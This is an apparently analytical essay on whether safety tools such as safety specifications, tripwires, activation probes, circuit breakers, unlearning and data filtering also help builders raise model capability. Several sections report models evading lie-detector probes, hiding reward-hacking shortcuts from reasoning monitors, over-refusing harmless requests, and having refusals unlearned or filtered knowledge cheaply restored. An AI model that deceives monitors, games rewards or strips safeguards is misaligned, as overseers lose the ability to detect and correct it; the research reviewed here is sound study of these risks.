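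A specification that states only what is forbidden is less likely to help train stronger systems. Clause 1 of the list example forbids answers outside a certain range, and a program that always returns 0 satisfies it. A system can usually obey a list of prohibitions by doing nothing, so a model rewarded only for obeying them could earn full marks without learning any task. Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able to satisfy its safety specification completely, because this relieves the pressure to keep optimising, whereas a builder wants a reward that keeps rising as the model becomes more able.

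Prohibitions can still help a developer train a stronger system when combined with a task. A ban on reading past the end of a list rejects many faulty programs and no correct ones, so the developer would want it anyway. But a ban on making listed pathogens would reject almost nothing a model produces while writing accounting software.

### Proving that a program never does something

Even a narrow prohibition can be used to train a model's proof skills. Suppose a builder gives a model a finished program and asks it to prove that the program never exceeds a spending limit. The model can't change the program, so it can no longer succeed by producing one that does nothing. It has to find invariants and prove that they hold, which takes the same skills as proving that the program does its job.

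The specialist model used by Ma and colleagues shows that this kind of practice can be useful elsewhere. It was trained only to supply missing proofs for finished programs, but it also helped the main model with programs the main model had just written. Success on DafnyBench was 93.5% with the specialist and 88.7% without it. However, the specialist was trained on specifications of both what programs should achieve and what they should avoid, and it was helping with more proofs in the same language. The result therefore doesn't show that training on prohibitions alone would be enough, or that the skill would extend to tasks without proofs.

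If prohibitions are enough, a large public library of safety specifications would give builders more proof problems to train on, even if they didn't care about the hazards. Tan notes that verified programs are scarce, so such a library could be valuable now. It would matter less once builders could generate as many proof problems as they wanted.

Researchers could test this by training three copies of one model for the same amount of computing time. One copy would learn to prove that finished programs obey prohibitions, such as never sending data to an unapproved address. Another would learn to prove that the same programs produce the right results. The third, a control, would train on the programs without proofs. They would then compare all three copies on ordinary programming, mathematics and science, with length limits generous enough that shorter answers gave no advantage.

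If the copy trained on prohibitions did better than the control, safety specifications could be used to raise capability. If only the copy trained on correct results did better, the useful part would be the description of the task, and a builder could ignore the prohibitions. If neither did better, proof training would teach a narrow skill, valuable mainly to people who want verified software or mathematics.

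A builder who already trains on many correctness proofs would need a separate test, because *G*, the gain from knowing a technique, depends on what he already has. Researchers could add the prohibitions to his training while keeping the total amount of training the same. If the resulting model were no better at ordinary tasks or at writing proofs in general, that would be good evidence that the specifications were inert for him, even if they had helped a model that had not practised writing proofs.

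## Are tripwires of any use to a builder who does not want to stop?

A tripwire lets a system run until a specified warning sign appears, then halts it or raises an alarm, whereas a proof checker holds back every output until it passes. In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about controlling AI systems far more capable than people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described tripwires as mechanisms that automatically react to "containment failure or attempted transgression". He counted them among the methods that restrict what a system can do rather than shape its goals.

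*From: Superintelligence*, a set of notes on the book, describes a tripwire as a mechanism that constantly runs diagnostic tests on a system, possibly without the system's knowledge, and shuts it down if it detects suspicious behaviour. Some tripwires watch for particular acts, such as an attempt to communicate with the outside world. Others test the system's abilities.

*Superintelligence 13*, a post about this part of the book, objects that tripwires only stall a superintelligent system and offer no safe way to use its full capacity, so someone less careful could overtake it with an unconstrained system. By this argument, a builder who does not want to stop has no use for a tripwire. But a tripwire consists of a detector, a trigger condition and a response, and the builder can use any of these without the others.

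The Carnegie Endowment (2024) suggests pairing capability tripwires with the hardest tests anyone could run. In one example, a model has to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical or biological weapon. A model that passed would also be an excellent laboratory instructor, so the builder could use the test to compare his models and ignore the instruction to stop.

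### Detectors that read internal activity

Many current detectors look inside the model. As a language model processes each token, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

*p* = *σ*(*w* · *a* + *b*)

Here *σ* is the same function as in the training of reward models, *a* is the list of activations, and developers choose the weights *w* and the constant *b* to fit labelled examples. A total of −7 gives a probability of about 0.1% that the text is harmful, and a total of 2 gives 88%. The trigger condition is a threshold on *p*. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation.

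*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The training labels mark only whole exchanges with a user as harmful or harmless, but the probe has to judge an answer while the model is still writing it. The researchers therefore average the probe's score over a sliding window of tokens, so that one odd token cannot set off the alarm.

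The probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language model trained as a classifier. The system flagged 0.05% of exchanges in Anthropic's ordinary traffic. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat it, and none found a single method that got the model to answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would.

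Such detectors now need much less compute. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that Anthropic's first version added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues built an intermediate version that used about 50% more compute than the first, then cut its compute by a factor of more than 40. If those ratios hold for ordinary traffic, the detector now adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model.

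Google's experience is similar. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that the best probes performed about as well as classifiers based on the much larger Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and cost much less to run. Google DeepMind has since deployed probes against people who use its models for cyberattacks.

A probe doesn't change the model's weights, so an exchange that it doesn't flag gets the same answer as before. A flag rate of 0.05% reduces ordinary performance by at most one answer in 2,000.

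### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers build the detector and the response into the model's weights. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained models on two collections of text, one of harmful answers and the other of ordinary conversations and appropriate refusals. Let *h*₀ be the original model's activations on a piece of text, and *h* those of the model in training. On harmful text, the training minimises

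max(0, cos(*h*, *h*₀))

The cosine is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Training therefore pushes the model's internal state on harmful text away from the state that used to produce that text. On ordinary text, training minimises the distance between *h* and *h*₀, which keeps the model's other behaviour intact. The harmful-text term starts with a high weight, which falls until the two terms count equally. When the finished model begins a harmful answer, its internal state moves away from the one that would have produced the rest, and it usually cannot complete the answer.

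Zou and colleagues compared this with probes that halt the model and substitute a refusal. They averaged the results over plain harmful requests and four kinds of attack, and set the probes' thresholds so that all the methods refused roughly the same share of ordinary requests.

| Model | Safeguard | Harmful requests answered | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Refusal training only | 80.6% | 2.0% |
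| | Linear probe | 19.0% | 3.6% |
| | Small neural network as probe | 14.3% | 3.6% |
| | Circuit breakers | 11.2% | 3.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | Refusal training only | 32.6% | 2.2% |
| | Linear probe | 9.0% | 6.2% |
| | Small neural network as probe | 6.8% | 6.2% |
| | Circuit breakers | 3.1% | 6.2% |

Schwinn (2024) argues in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* that the original paper may overestimate how well circuit breakers withstand attacks. Circuit breakers had little effect on ordinary performance. On MT-Bench, which scores conversation out of ten, Mistral fell from 7.60 to 7.53 and Llama from 8.05 to 8.00. The average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed at 65.4 for Mistral and fell from 68.8 to 68.3 for Llama. The rise in refusals is a clearer loss, since Llama now refuses about one ordinary request in 25 that it used to answer.

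One of their models, Cygnet, seems to be an exception, but its higher scores probably came from methods other than circuit breakers. Cygnet is a version of Llama 3 8B that combines circuit breakers with other methods of controlling internal states. It scored 71.9 on the knowledge and reasoning tests, 3.1 points above the original, whereas circuit breakers alone slightly lowered Llama 3 8B's scores.

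A builder could try to use circuit breakers against other unwanted behavior, such as mistakes in algebra. The procedure needs only two collections of examples, and Zou and colleagues suggest using it against leaks of private information and copyrighted text. But it makes an internal state unusable without teaching the model a better one, so a model that broke down whenever it was about to make a mistake would still not know the right answer. The breakdown might help a little, because gibberish is easier to spot than a plausible error and the builder could ask again. This would work only if mistakes had a distinctive internal state, which the experiments on harmful text don't establish.

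### What is a halt worth?

An unrestricted builder gains nothing from stopping a capable system because it has begun to describe a nerve agent. But he can use the same mechanism to stop failing attempts at a task, which saves computation. Suppose that 95% of attempts at a problem fail, and that a probe detects half of those failures a quarter of the way through without ever stopping a good attempt. The average attempt then uses 1 − 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 64%, of the computation of a full attempt, so the builder can make 55% more attempts with the same chips.

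### A detector with little to offer

With the original trigger, the detector may be nearly useless to him too. If its flags are unrelated to success, it can't help him choose among answers, just as the filter for threats and abuse can't. If 5% of 100,000 answers are right and the detector flags one in 1,000, discarding the flagged answers removes about five right ones and 95 wrong ones, which leaves the success rate at 5%.

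Even a flag that always fell on wrong answers would hardly help. If *p* is the success rate and *φ* the share of outputs flagged, discarding the flagged ones can raise the success rate to at most

*p* / (1 − *φ*)

If *p* is 5% and *φ* is 0.1%, the limit is 5.005%. If an alarm flagged 60% of outputs and all the flagged outputs were wrong, the rate would rise to 12.5%.

Rare flags also make a poor reward. Some reinforcement learning methods sample a group of answers to each prompt and learn from the differences between their rewards. If one answer in a thousand is flagged, a group of eight contains a flagged answer with probability 1 − 0.999⁸, or about 0.8%. If the flag is the only source of reward, all the answers in each of the other 99.2% of groups get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them.

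A builder with access to the probe can get around this by ranking all his outputs by their scores. The probe scores every output, and flags are rare only because its owner set a high threshold. Whether the ranking is useful depends on what the probe detects. A score for resemblance to weapons advice, however finely graded, should be almost no help in picking the right one of ten algebra answers.

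An alarm can help with debugging even if it rarely goes off. If it flags 0.1% of a million outputs, the builder has 1,000 to read. When the alarm detects models tampering with the tests they are supposed to pass, those outputs could show which training tasks to repair. A builder who does not want to stop could still use them, though he could ignore 1,000 cases of weapons advice.

### Probes as rewards

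The clearest reuse of a detector comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to make fewer false claims. They note that researchers had mostly used such detectors, which read a model's internal states, to monitor or steer finished models. They adopted a recent probe design from that earlier research.

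The researchers had Gemma write long answers to factual questions about subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model with web search, marked each factual claim as supported or not. The researchers used these labels to train one probe to find claims and another to estimate whether a claim was false. When the second probe flags a claim, the system prompts Gemma to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes score the retractions and corrections, and those scores form the main part of the reward.

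False claims fell by 58% when the system sampled 32 responses to each alarm and used the probes to help choose among them. Ten percentage points came from the trained model writing fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 came from inserting the corrections while the model was still writing, which seems to have led it to write the rest of the answer more carefully. The remaining 13 came from the corrections themselves. The untrained model reduced false claims by roughly 31% when it had the same alarms and inserted its own corrections, so a builder could get much of the benefit without any training.

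The model made 63.4 factual claims per answer without inserted corrections, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not achieve this by saying less. Its more accurate answers are a gain in capability, because writing accurately about law or biology is an ordinary task.

General ability seems to have stayed the same. School mathematics scores went from 72.3 to 73.0, graduate science from 26.3 to 27.3 and competition mathematics from 23.3 to 23.0, while the broad knowledge test MMLU fell from 69.2 to 67.2. However, these tests may have missed a change, because the researchers' set-up drew out far less than the model could do. Google's published scores for the untrained model were 94.4 in school mathematics and 83.8 in competition mathematics.

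Cost may matter more to a builder than the drop in false claims. Computing the rewards for the first 300 training steps with the probes cost about $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that having Gemini check the answers would have cost about $344,064, some 90 times as much. A builder with a fixed budget could spend the difference on more training. Using the probes to choose among 256 responses also succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than using Gemma's written grades of its own responses.

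Other researchers have used the method for ordinary tasks from the start. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses probes to estimate whether an answer meets each criterion on a marking scheme, and rewards the model accordingly. Labeling the 500 responses used for the reward probe cost about $2.43. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) builds reward models from the activations of models that handle both text and images, using at most 130 examples.

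These projects don't show that safety research was necessary, because probing is an old, general interpretability tool and a builder could have thought of using it to reward a model. Monitoring research has added better engineering. In an earlier version of Anthropic's system, which had no probes, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed about 10% of exchanges on to it. The average check therefore used 1/3 + 1/10, or about 43%, of the compute the second classifier would have used alone. Prasad and colleagues propose the same arrangement for rewards, with a more compute-intensive judge used only when the probe is unsure.

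### How training can spoil a detector

A detector that works well on a finished model may stop working once developers train a model against it. In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) analyses an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses reward when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If a violation brings an extra reward *g*, and the monitor catches it with probability *d* and imposes a penalty *k*, the violation increases the agent's expected reward whenever *g* is greater than *dk*. More training can then make the agent better at avoiding detection instead of safer.

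*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) tested this with 65,000 pairs of truthful and deceptive answers. Cundy and Gleave trained a probe to detect lies on 5% of the data and used it to help label the rest. An undetected lie earned 2 points, the truth 1 and a detected lie −1. If the probe caught every lie with the same probability *d*, lying would earn 2 − 3*d* points on average, less than the truth whenever *d* is above one third.

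But a probe tends to miss some kinds of lie more than others, and a model that learns from its own attempts can drift towards the kinds it misses. In some of Cundy and Gleave's runs, such models lied more than 85% of the time. They became honest when the probe caught a large enough share of lies, or when a strong penalty kept them close to the model they started from. Models that learned only from the fixed pairs lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates.

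*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a related problem at Google. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts (earning the reward without doing the task properly) mistakenly covered the model's written reasoning as well as its solutions. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from the company's safety report. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

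If those signs track the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2). Someone reading the model's reasoning could have found 89% of the shortcuts at the start of training but only 64% at the end. In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. This was one small run, unconnected to any model that Google released, and the detector worked on written text, not activations. Google cites the run as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

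The unrestricted builder would also want to avoid this outcome, because it would take away his easiest way to find out why a model is not learning its task. Prasad and colleagues reduced the risk by running their reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model, so that training could not change the activations the probes measured. After 360 training steps, the probes chose equally good corrections whether they ran on the frozen copy or on the trained model, and the trained model was actually making fewer false claims. The researchers caution that longer training might change this.

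Builders can therefore reuse the method of detection, at some risk to the detector. It is less clear whether they could use a finished safety detector without changing what it detects. Researchers could test this with little compute by using the raw score from a probe for weapons advice to choose among ten answers to each of 10,000 ordinary problems in mathematics, programming and science. If the chosen answers were right no more often than randomly chosen ones, that would be good evidence that the score is useless for selecting answers to such problems. If they were right several percentage points more often, the probe would be picking up something about the quality of an answer as well as its danger, and a builder could use it unchanged.

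## Can making a model forget be used to make it better?

A probe for weapons advice leaves the model's knowledge intact, so anyone who gets past the probe can still reach it. Unlearning is an attempt to remove chosen knowledge or behaviour from a trained model while keeping the rest. Even an unrestricted builder, who wants his model to know as much as possible, might have a use for it. Models also learn things that make them worse, such as wrong labels and obsolete code, and a method that erases hazardous facts might erase these too.

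### How RMU works

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the WMDP questions on hazardous knowledge and a method called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). RMU needs two collections of text, a forget set and a retain set. In the paper, the forget set contained biology papers and GitHub documents related to the hazards in the test, and the retain set contained general text from Wikipedia.

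Like circuit breakers, RMU works on the model's activations. Let *h*(*t*) be the activations for token *t* at a chosen layer of the model in training, and *h*₀(*t*) those of the original model. Training minimises

*L* = average over the forget set of ‖*h*(*t*) − *c****u***‖² + *α* × average over the retain set of ‖*h*(*t*) − *h*₀(*t*)‖²

The double bars denote the length of a vector, so each term is an average squared distance. The vector ***u*** has length one and a random direction, which is drawn once and kept fixed. The constant *c* sets how large the activations on hazardous text should become, and *α* sets how much the retain set counts.

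The first term pushes the model towards the same meaningless internal state for all hazardous text. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that later layers have difficulty processing the enlarged activations this produces. The second term keeps the model's internal state on harmless text close to what it was before training. Training adjusts only three layers, which saves memory.

They tried RMU on three models. Guessing would score about 25% on the first three tests in the table.

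| Model | Hazardous biology | Cybersecurity hazards | MMLU (broad knowledge) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi 34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |

RMU did much better than earlier methods. One of these, LLMU, lowered Zephyr's biology score only to 59.5 but cut its MMLU score to 44.7 and its MT-Bench score to 1.00. RMU's average losses were small, but scores on introductory virology and computer security fell sharply, while those on college biology and college computer science changed little.

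*Beyond Forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trade-off with a variant that adds the random list to the original activations instead of replacing them. The average of the two hazard scores fell to about 25% in both main models, but MMLU scores also fell, by 2.5 points for Zephyr and 6.0 for Mistral 7B.

### Hidden or gone?

A model that fails questions about a hazard may have lost the knowledge or may still have it but be unable to use it. Li and colleagues trained linear probes on the unlearned models' activations, and the probes did only slightly better than guessing. They took this as a sign that RMU does more than hide the knowledge. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) consider probes too weak to settle the question, because information can be present in the weights without appearing in the activations.

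Deeb and Roger count a fact as removed only if the weights after unlearning would have been the same, apart from chance, had the fact been different. For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it dated from 1949 instead, a model that had truly lost the date would end up with the same weights. In symbols,

*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0

where *θ* is the weights before unlearning, *U* the unlearning procedure and *Y* the answer. *I* is the mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another.

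Nobody can directly calculate whether a large model's weights still contain the facts it was meant to forget, so researchers test this by retraining the model. They choose facts that don't help much in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and unlearn all of them. Then they retrain the model on four fifths of the facts and test it on the rest. Retraining should not teach the model the held-back facts, so if it gets them right, they must still have been in the weights. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-back facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy on them after the same retraining.

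On facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for RMU and two other methods, as long as the unlearning had not badly damaged the rest of the model. This rate slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing also earns points. If the original model scored 60% on questions with four options, an 88% recovery rate would mean a score of about 53%. Guessing alone would score 25%, so the model would have regained 79% of its original advantage over guessing, and most of the knowledge would still have been there.

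Deeb and Roger found one partial exception. They fine-tuned the model on invented birthdays and then made it unlearn them. Two of the three unlearning methods had recovery rates below 35%, close to the 31% accuracy of a model that had never seen the birthdays. The third, RMU, still had a high recovery rate. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse, so tests on fine-tuned facts may make unlearning look more thorough than it is.

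A low recovery rate would not prove that the facts were removed either, since a method might hide each one in a different part of the network. The post *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* attributes RMU's effect partly to junk that floods the model's internal activity and partly to a deeper change that remains after the junk is removed.

When RMU lowers a model's virology score, *D*, the effect on the treated copy, is negative. But a drop in scores straight after unlearning is not evidence of a lasting loss of capability. Deeb and Roger retrained on only 628 questions, so a builder who holds the weights might recover much of the lost capability with little retraining, unless the developer had also made the model resist it. However, Deeb and Roger measured whether the targeted facts returned, and neighbouring knowledge that the method damaged by accident may respond differently to retraining.

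### Erasing outdated code

Makers of software libraries sometimes retire a function and recommend a new one. A model trained on old code may keep suggesting the retired function, which can stop working in later versions. In *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) tried to make three small coding models forget such functions.

Liu and colleagues began with 145 pairs of retired and recommended functions from eight Python libraries and collected real code in which the recommended function came next. They had each model continue each piece five times. They kept the cases in which at least one continuation used the retired function, ran the unlearning on half of them and tested the models on the other half.

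The best of their eight unlearning methods overall was gradient difference, which minimises

*L* = −*L*(forget) + *α* *L*(retain)

Each *L* on the right is the model's usual prediction error. Because of the minus sign, training makes the retired function less likely. The retain set consisted of continuations of the same code that the model itself had written using other functions. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Coder 3B on the held-out cases. HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, measures general ability.

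| Method | Used retired function | Used recommended function | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9% | 20.0% | 51.8% |
| Gradient difference | 5.1% | 35.8% | 51.2% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 12.9% | 28.1% | 53.0% |
| Gradient ascent (forget set only) | 2.0% | 4.0% | 42.7% |
| Random labels | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| AdaLoRA-L (editing towards the new function) | 0.7% | 86.2% | 4.3% |

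Gradient difference made the model use the retired functions far less and the recommended ones more, and the model solved only one fewer of HumanEval's 164 problems. A company that sells a programming assistant would want this result even if it had no interest in safety. The cruder methods also suppressed the retired functions but made the model worse at programming, as did AdaLoRA-L, which trains the model to write one particular replacement.

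The gain was smaller in the other two models. Gradient difference raised use of the recommended functions from 14.5% to 15.1% in StarCoder2 and from 16.7% to 19.6% in DeepSeek-Coder. Liu and colleagues counted function names in these continuations instead of running the code, so the table doesn't show how many more programs worked.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from forgetting. Gradient difference also trains the model on acceptable continuations, and the comparison includes no method that does only that. If ordinary training on the retain set worked equally well, the builder would not need unlearning. The gradient ascent results suggest that forgetting alone is not enough, since that method made Qwen2.5-Coder use both the old and the new functions less.

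### Repairing a model trained on bad data

Developers sometimes discover only after training that some of their data was wrong or that an attacker had tampered with it. In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) studied how to repair image classifiers in this situation. They judged each method by the repaired classifier's accuracy on the corrupted images, scored against the correct labels, and on clean images. Both are ordinary measures of capability, so unlearning here has the same aim as capability work.

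The experiments used three kinds of corruption. In the first, randomly chosen images had wrong labels. In the second, the labels of images from two classes were swapped. In the third, images with an added visual pattern were all given the label of one fixed class. The share of corrupted images that the developer had found ranged from 10% to 100%.

If the developer has found all the images with the added pattern, he can delete them and train again, though this is expensive for a large model. If he has found only some, retraining may not help, because a few remaining images are enough to teach the model the false association again. Methods that train on the supposedly clean data have the same problem, while methods that avoid that data tend to reduce the model's general accuracy.

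Their own method, REM, adds new neurons to the network, steers the effect of the corrupted data into them, and then removes them or switches them off. They report that it was the only method to do well across all three kinds of corruption and the whole range of discovery rates. They tested it on two types of network and two sets of small images. This shows that unlearning can restore capability in classifiers, but language models learn from far more varied data, for which the correct label is often harder to determine.

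### Erasing refusals

Unlearning can also remove other safety measures. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) used an existing unlearning method to make models unlearn refusals in a single subject. They had in mind uses such as medical chatbots, which may need to give advice that a general assistant should refuse to give. They tested two models of about seven billion parameters each on seven areas of safety and on MMLU.

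When the researchers targeted cybersecurity, refusals in that area fell from 67% to 6% in Mistral and from 93% to 10% in Qwen. MMLU scores barely changed, from 59.1 to 59.4 in Mistral and from 71.7 to 71.5 in Qwen, partly because the researchers stopped training at a point where scores on five MMLU subjects had fallen by less than 3%.

The effect also spread to untargeted areas. Targeting a broader category called safety reduced Mistral's refusals on questions about bias from 96.5% to 39.5%. Adding examples of proper refusals from the other areas raised this only to 56.5%.

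An unrestricted builder might welcome the lost refusals and might also gain something on ordinary tasks. Qwen declined or deflected 51.5% of a set of harmless requests before the unlearning aimed at safety, and 10.5% after it. Its MMLU scores stayed steady, which suggests that the refusals had not been limiting the model's knowledge. A builder who trains his own model can leave out the refusal training, so the technique is useful mainly to one who starts from someone else's model.

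### Pointing RMU at something useful

These three projects used methods other than RMU, but Dang and colleagues modified RMU. They replaced its random list of numbers with the weights of a linear probe trained to tell true answers from false ones, then pushed the activations on hazardous text in the direction given by those weights.

As before, the models lost hazardous knowledge, but they also became more truthful. Mistral's score on one multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA rose from 28.2 to 34.1, while a random direction raised it only to 28.6. Its MMLU score fell from 59.6 to 53.0, so a builder using this method would get a more truthful model with less general knowledge.

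They got a larger effect with a direction that separates prompts containing five worked examples from prompts containing none. Qwen2.5-7B's score in school mathematics without examples rose from 10.1 to 47.2. But the original model scored 81.8 with the five examples in its prompt, and the altered model's MMLU score dropped from 71.8 to 58.7. A builder would therefore do much better to put the examples in the prompt than to alter the weights with this safety technique.

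Dang and colleagues also added a truthfulness direction while the model was running, without any unlearning, and its TruthfulQA scores also improved. The improvement therefore seems to come from the choice of direction rather than from forgetting, and builders can use that direction without RMU.

### When forgetting spreads

Erasing some of a model's knowledge can damage the rest, because the knowledge is connected. In the simplest case, a developer wants an image classifier to forget ten randomly chosen photographs of cats but keeps thousands of others in the training data. A classifier trained without the ten would still recognise most of them as cats, so a method that keeps training until the classifier gets all ten wrong has to damage its ability to recognise cats.

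Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, put this mathematically. If *n* randomly chosen examples are left out of training, the probability that the model's accuracy on them differs from its accuracy on new examples by *ε* or more is at most

2e^(−2*nε*²)

With 1,000 examples, the chance of a gap of five percentage points or more is at most 1.3%. A model that has forgotten correctly should therefore still do about as well on the forgotten examples as on any others.

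Many other methods, such as gradient difference, make the model worse on the forget set (ascent) and better on the retain set (descent). In experiments on image classifiers, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues found that most runs of such methods either changed little or broke the model. Some runs succeeded on one forget set, but they took about a quarter of the computation of full retraining to unlearn 0.2% of the data. In a simplified mathematical setting where the forget and retain data were correlated, the procedure could leave the model further from the properly retrained one than it had been at the start. For some sizes of forget set, even stopping early did not help, so the developer would have done better to leave the model alone.

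This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' good results for gradient difference, but the two groups had different aims. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues wanted to match a model that had never seen certain examples, while Liu and colleagues wanted to stop a habit wherever it appeared. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) proposes calling the first aim "untraining" and reserving "unlearning" for the second. Removing knowledge of bioweapons is unlearning in this sense, so poor performance on the forget set is part of the purpose.

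Removing hazardous knowledge can still damage related harmless knowledge. Li and colleagues had collected ordinary biology text to protect harmless biology, but RMU worked better when the retain set was quite different from the forget set, because similar text could reteach the model the forgotten material. Using only general Wikipedia text as the retain set gave RMU little basis for separating hazardous virology from introductory virology. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that RMU and similar methods disturb activations too indiscriminately, since different kinds of knowledge overlap inside the model. *K-Bench* (2026) warns that methods that change the weights can severely damage general ability.

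A developer can still use the technique despite this damage by keeping a copy of the original weights, testing each edit and discarding any that make the model worse.

### The eraser and the list of hazards

Unlearning is a general editing tool. Triantafillou and colleagues list uses that include removing personal data, toxic language, copyrighted books, artistic styles and the effects of data poisoning. The work on outdated code and corrupted images gives developers direct reasons to want effective unlearning, particularly when retraining would be too expensive. The evidence that RMU itself can improve models is weaker, because other methods could achieve the gains Dang and colleagues obtained with it using fewer resources.

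A list of hazardous facts to erase is much less useful to the builder. Erasing them removes knowledge he would rather keep, and it lowered MMLU scores in every model Li and colleagues tried. He could gain from the list only if losing those facts made the model better at other things. Researchers could check this by erasing hazardous facts from one copy of a model and an equal number of unrelated facts from another, then giving both copies and an untouched one the same further training. If the first copy did better than the untouched one on ordinary tasks, and the second did not, the choice of facts would matter to the builder.

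A builder who wants a model with expert knowledge of computer security may find the test questions more useful than the instruction to forget. Experts wrote several thousand questions at a cost of over $200,000, and stronger models tend to answer more of them correctly. The builder could use them as an exam and aim for a high score, although he already has many other tests of technical knowledge.

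## Does withholding training data, or locking a model against retraining, help an unrestricted builder?

Knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it, so *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) argues for acting earlier. Data filtering leaves chosen material out of the training data, so the model never learns it. A lock against retraining makes it harder for anyone with the weights to teach the model that material later. Both matter most for open-weight models, because developers cannot take back published weights.

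### Filtering out biological hazards

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage filter. For the first stage, a language model listed key terms from WMDP's unlearning collection of 24,453 documents on hazardous biology, and a program searched every training document for them. The filter kept documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the pretraining data, without further computation.

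The rest could go on to ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the researchers had trained on 198,184 labelled documents to distinguish hazardous biology from harmless biology and other text. It estimated the probability that each document was hazardous, and the researchers discarded those above a threshold. This second stage matters because a leaflet on covering your mouth when you cough may mention pathogens as often as a paper on making them more infectious. This stage used less than 1% of the computation used to train a model.

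O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. They trained one on the unfiltered data. For the "strong filter" models, they skipped the second stage and removed every document that the keyword search had flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents used in pretraining and 9.4% of those used in a final phase of more specialised text. For the "weak filter" models, they used the classifier in that final phase, which reduced the share removed there to 5.0%. They repeated a little of the remaining text for the filtered models so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens.

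### What the filtered models lost

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions, close to the 50% the unfiltered model had reached when the researchers stopped training it. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a 1,076-question version in which the model is never shown the options together, and the option it assigns the highest probability counts as its answer.

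On this second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, though circuit breakers lowered those scores slightly further. Scores on common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge outside biology did not decline overall.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on the hazardous documents. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps of such training, but the filtered models resisted it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly disabled circuit breakers.

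Overcoming this resistance costs a modest amount of money. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such training run costs about $50 for someone who already has suitable documents. O'Brien and colleagues expect the documents to be the main obstacle, since collecting good ones might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help.

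Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers that a layperson would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. When the prompt included the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. Adding circuit breakers prevented this, but no combination of filtering and circuit breakers withstood further training when the prompt also included the abstract.

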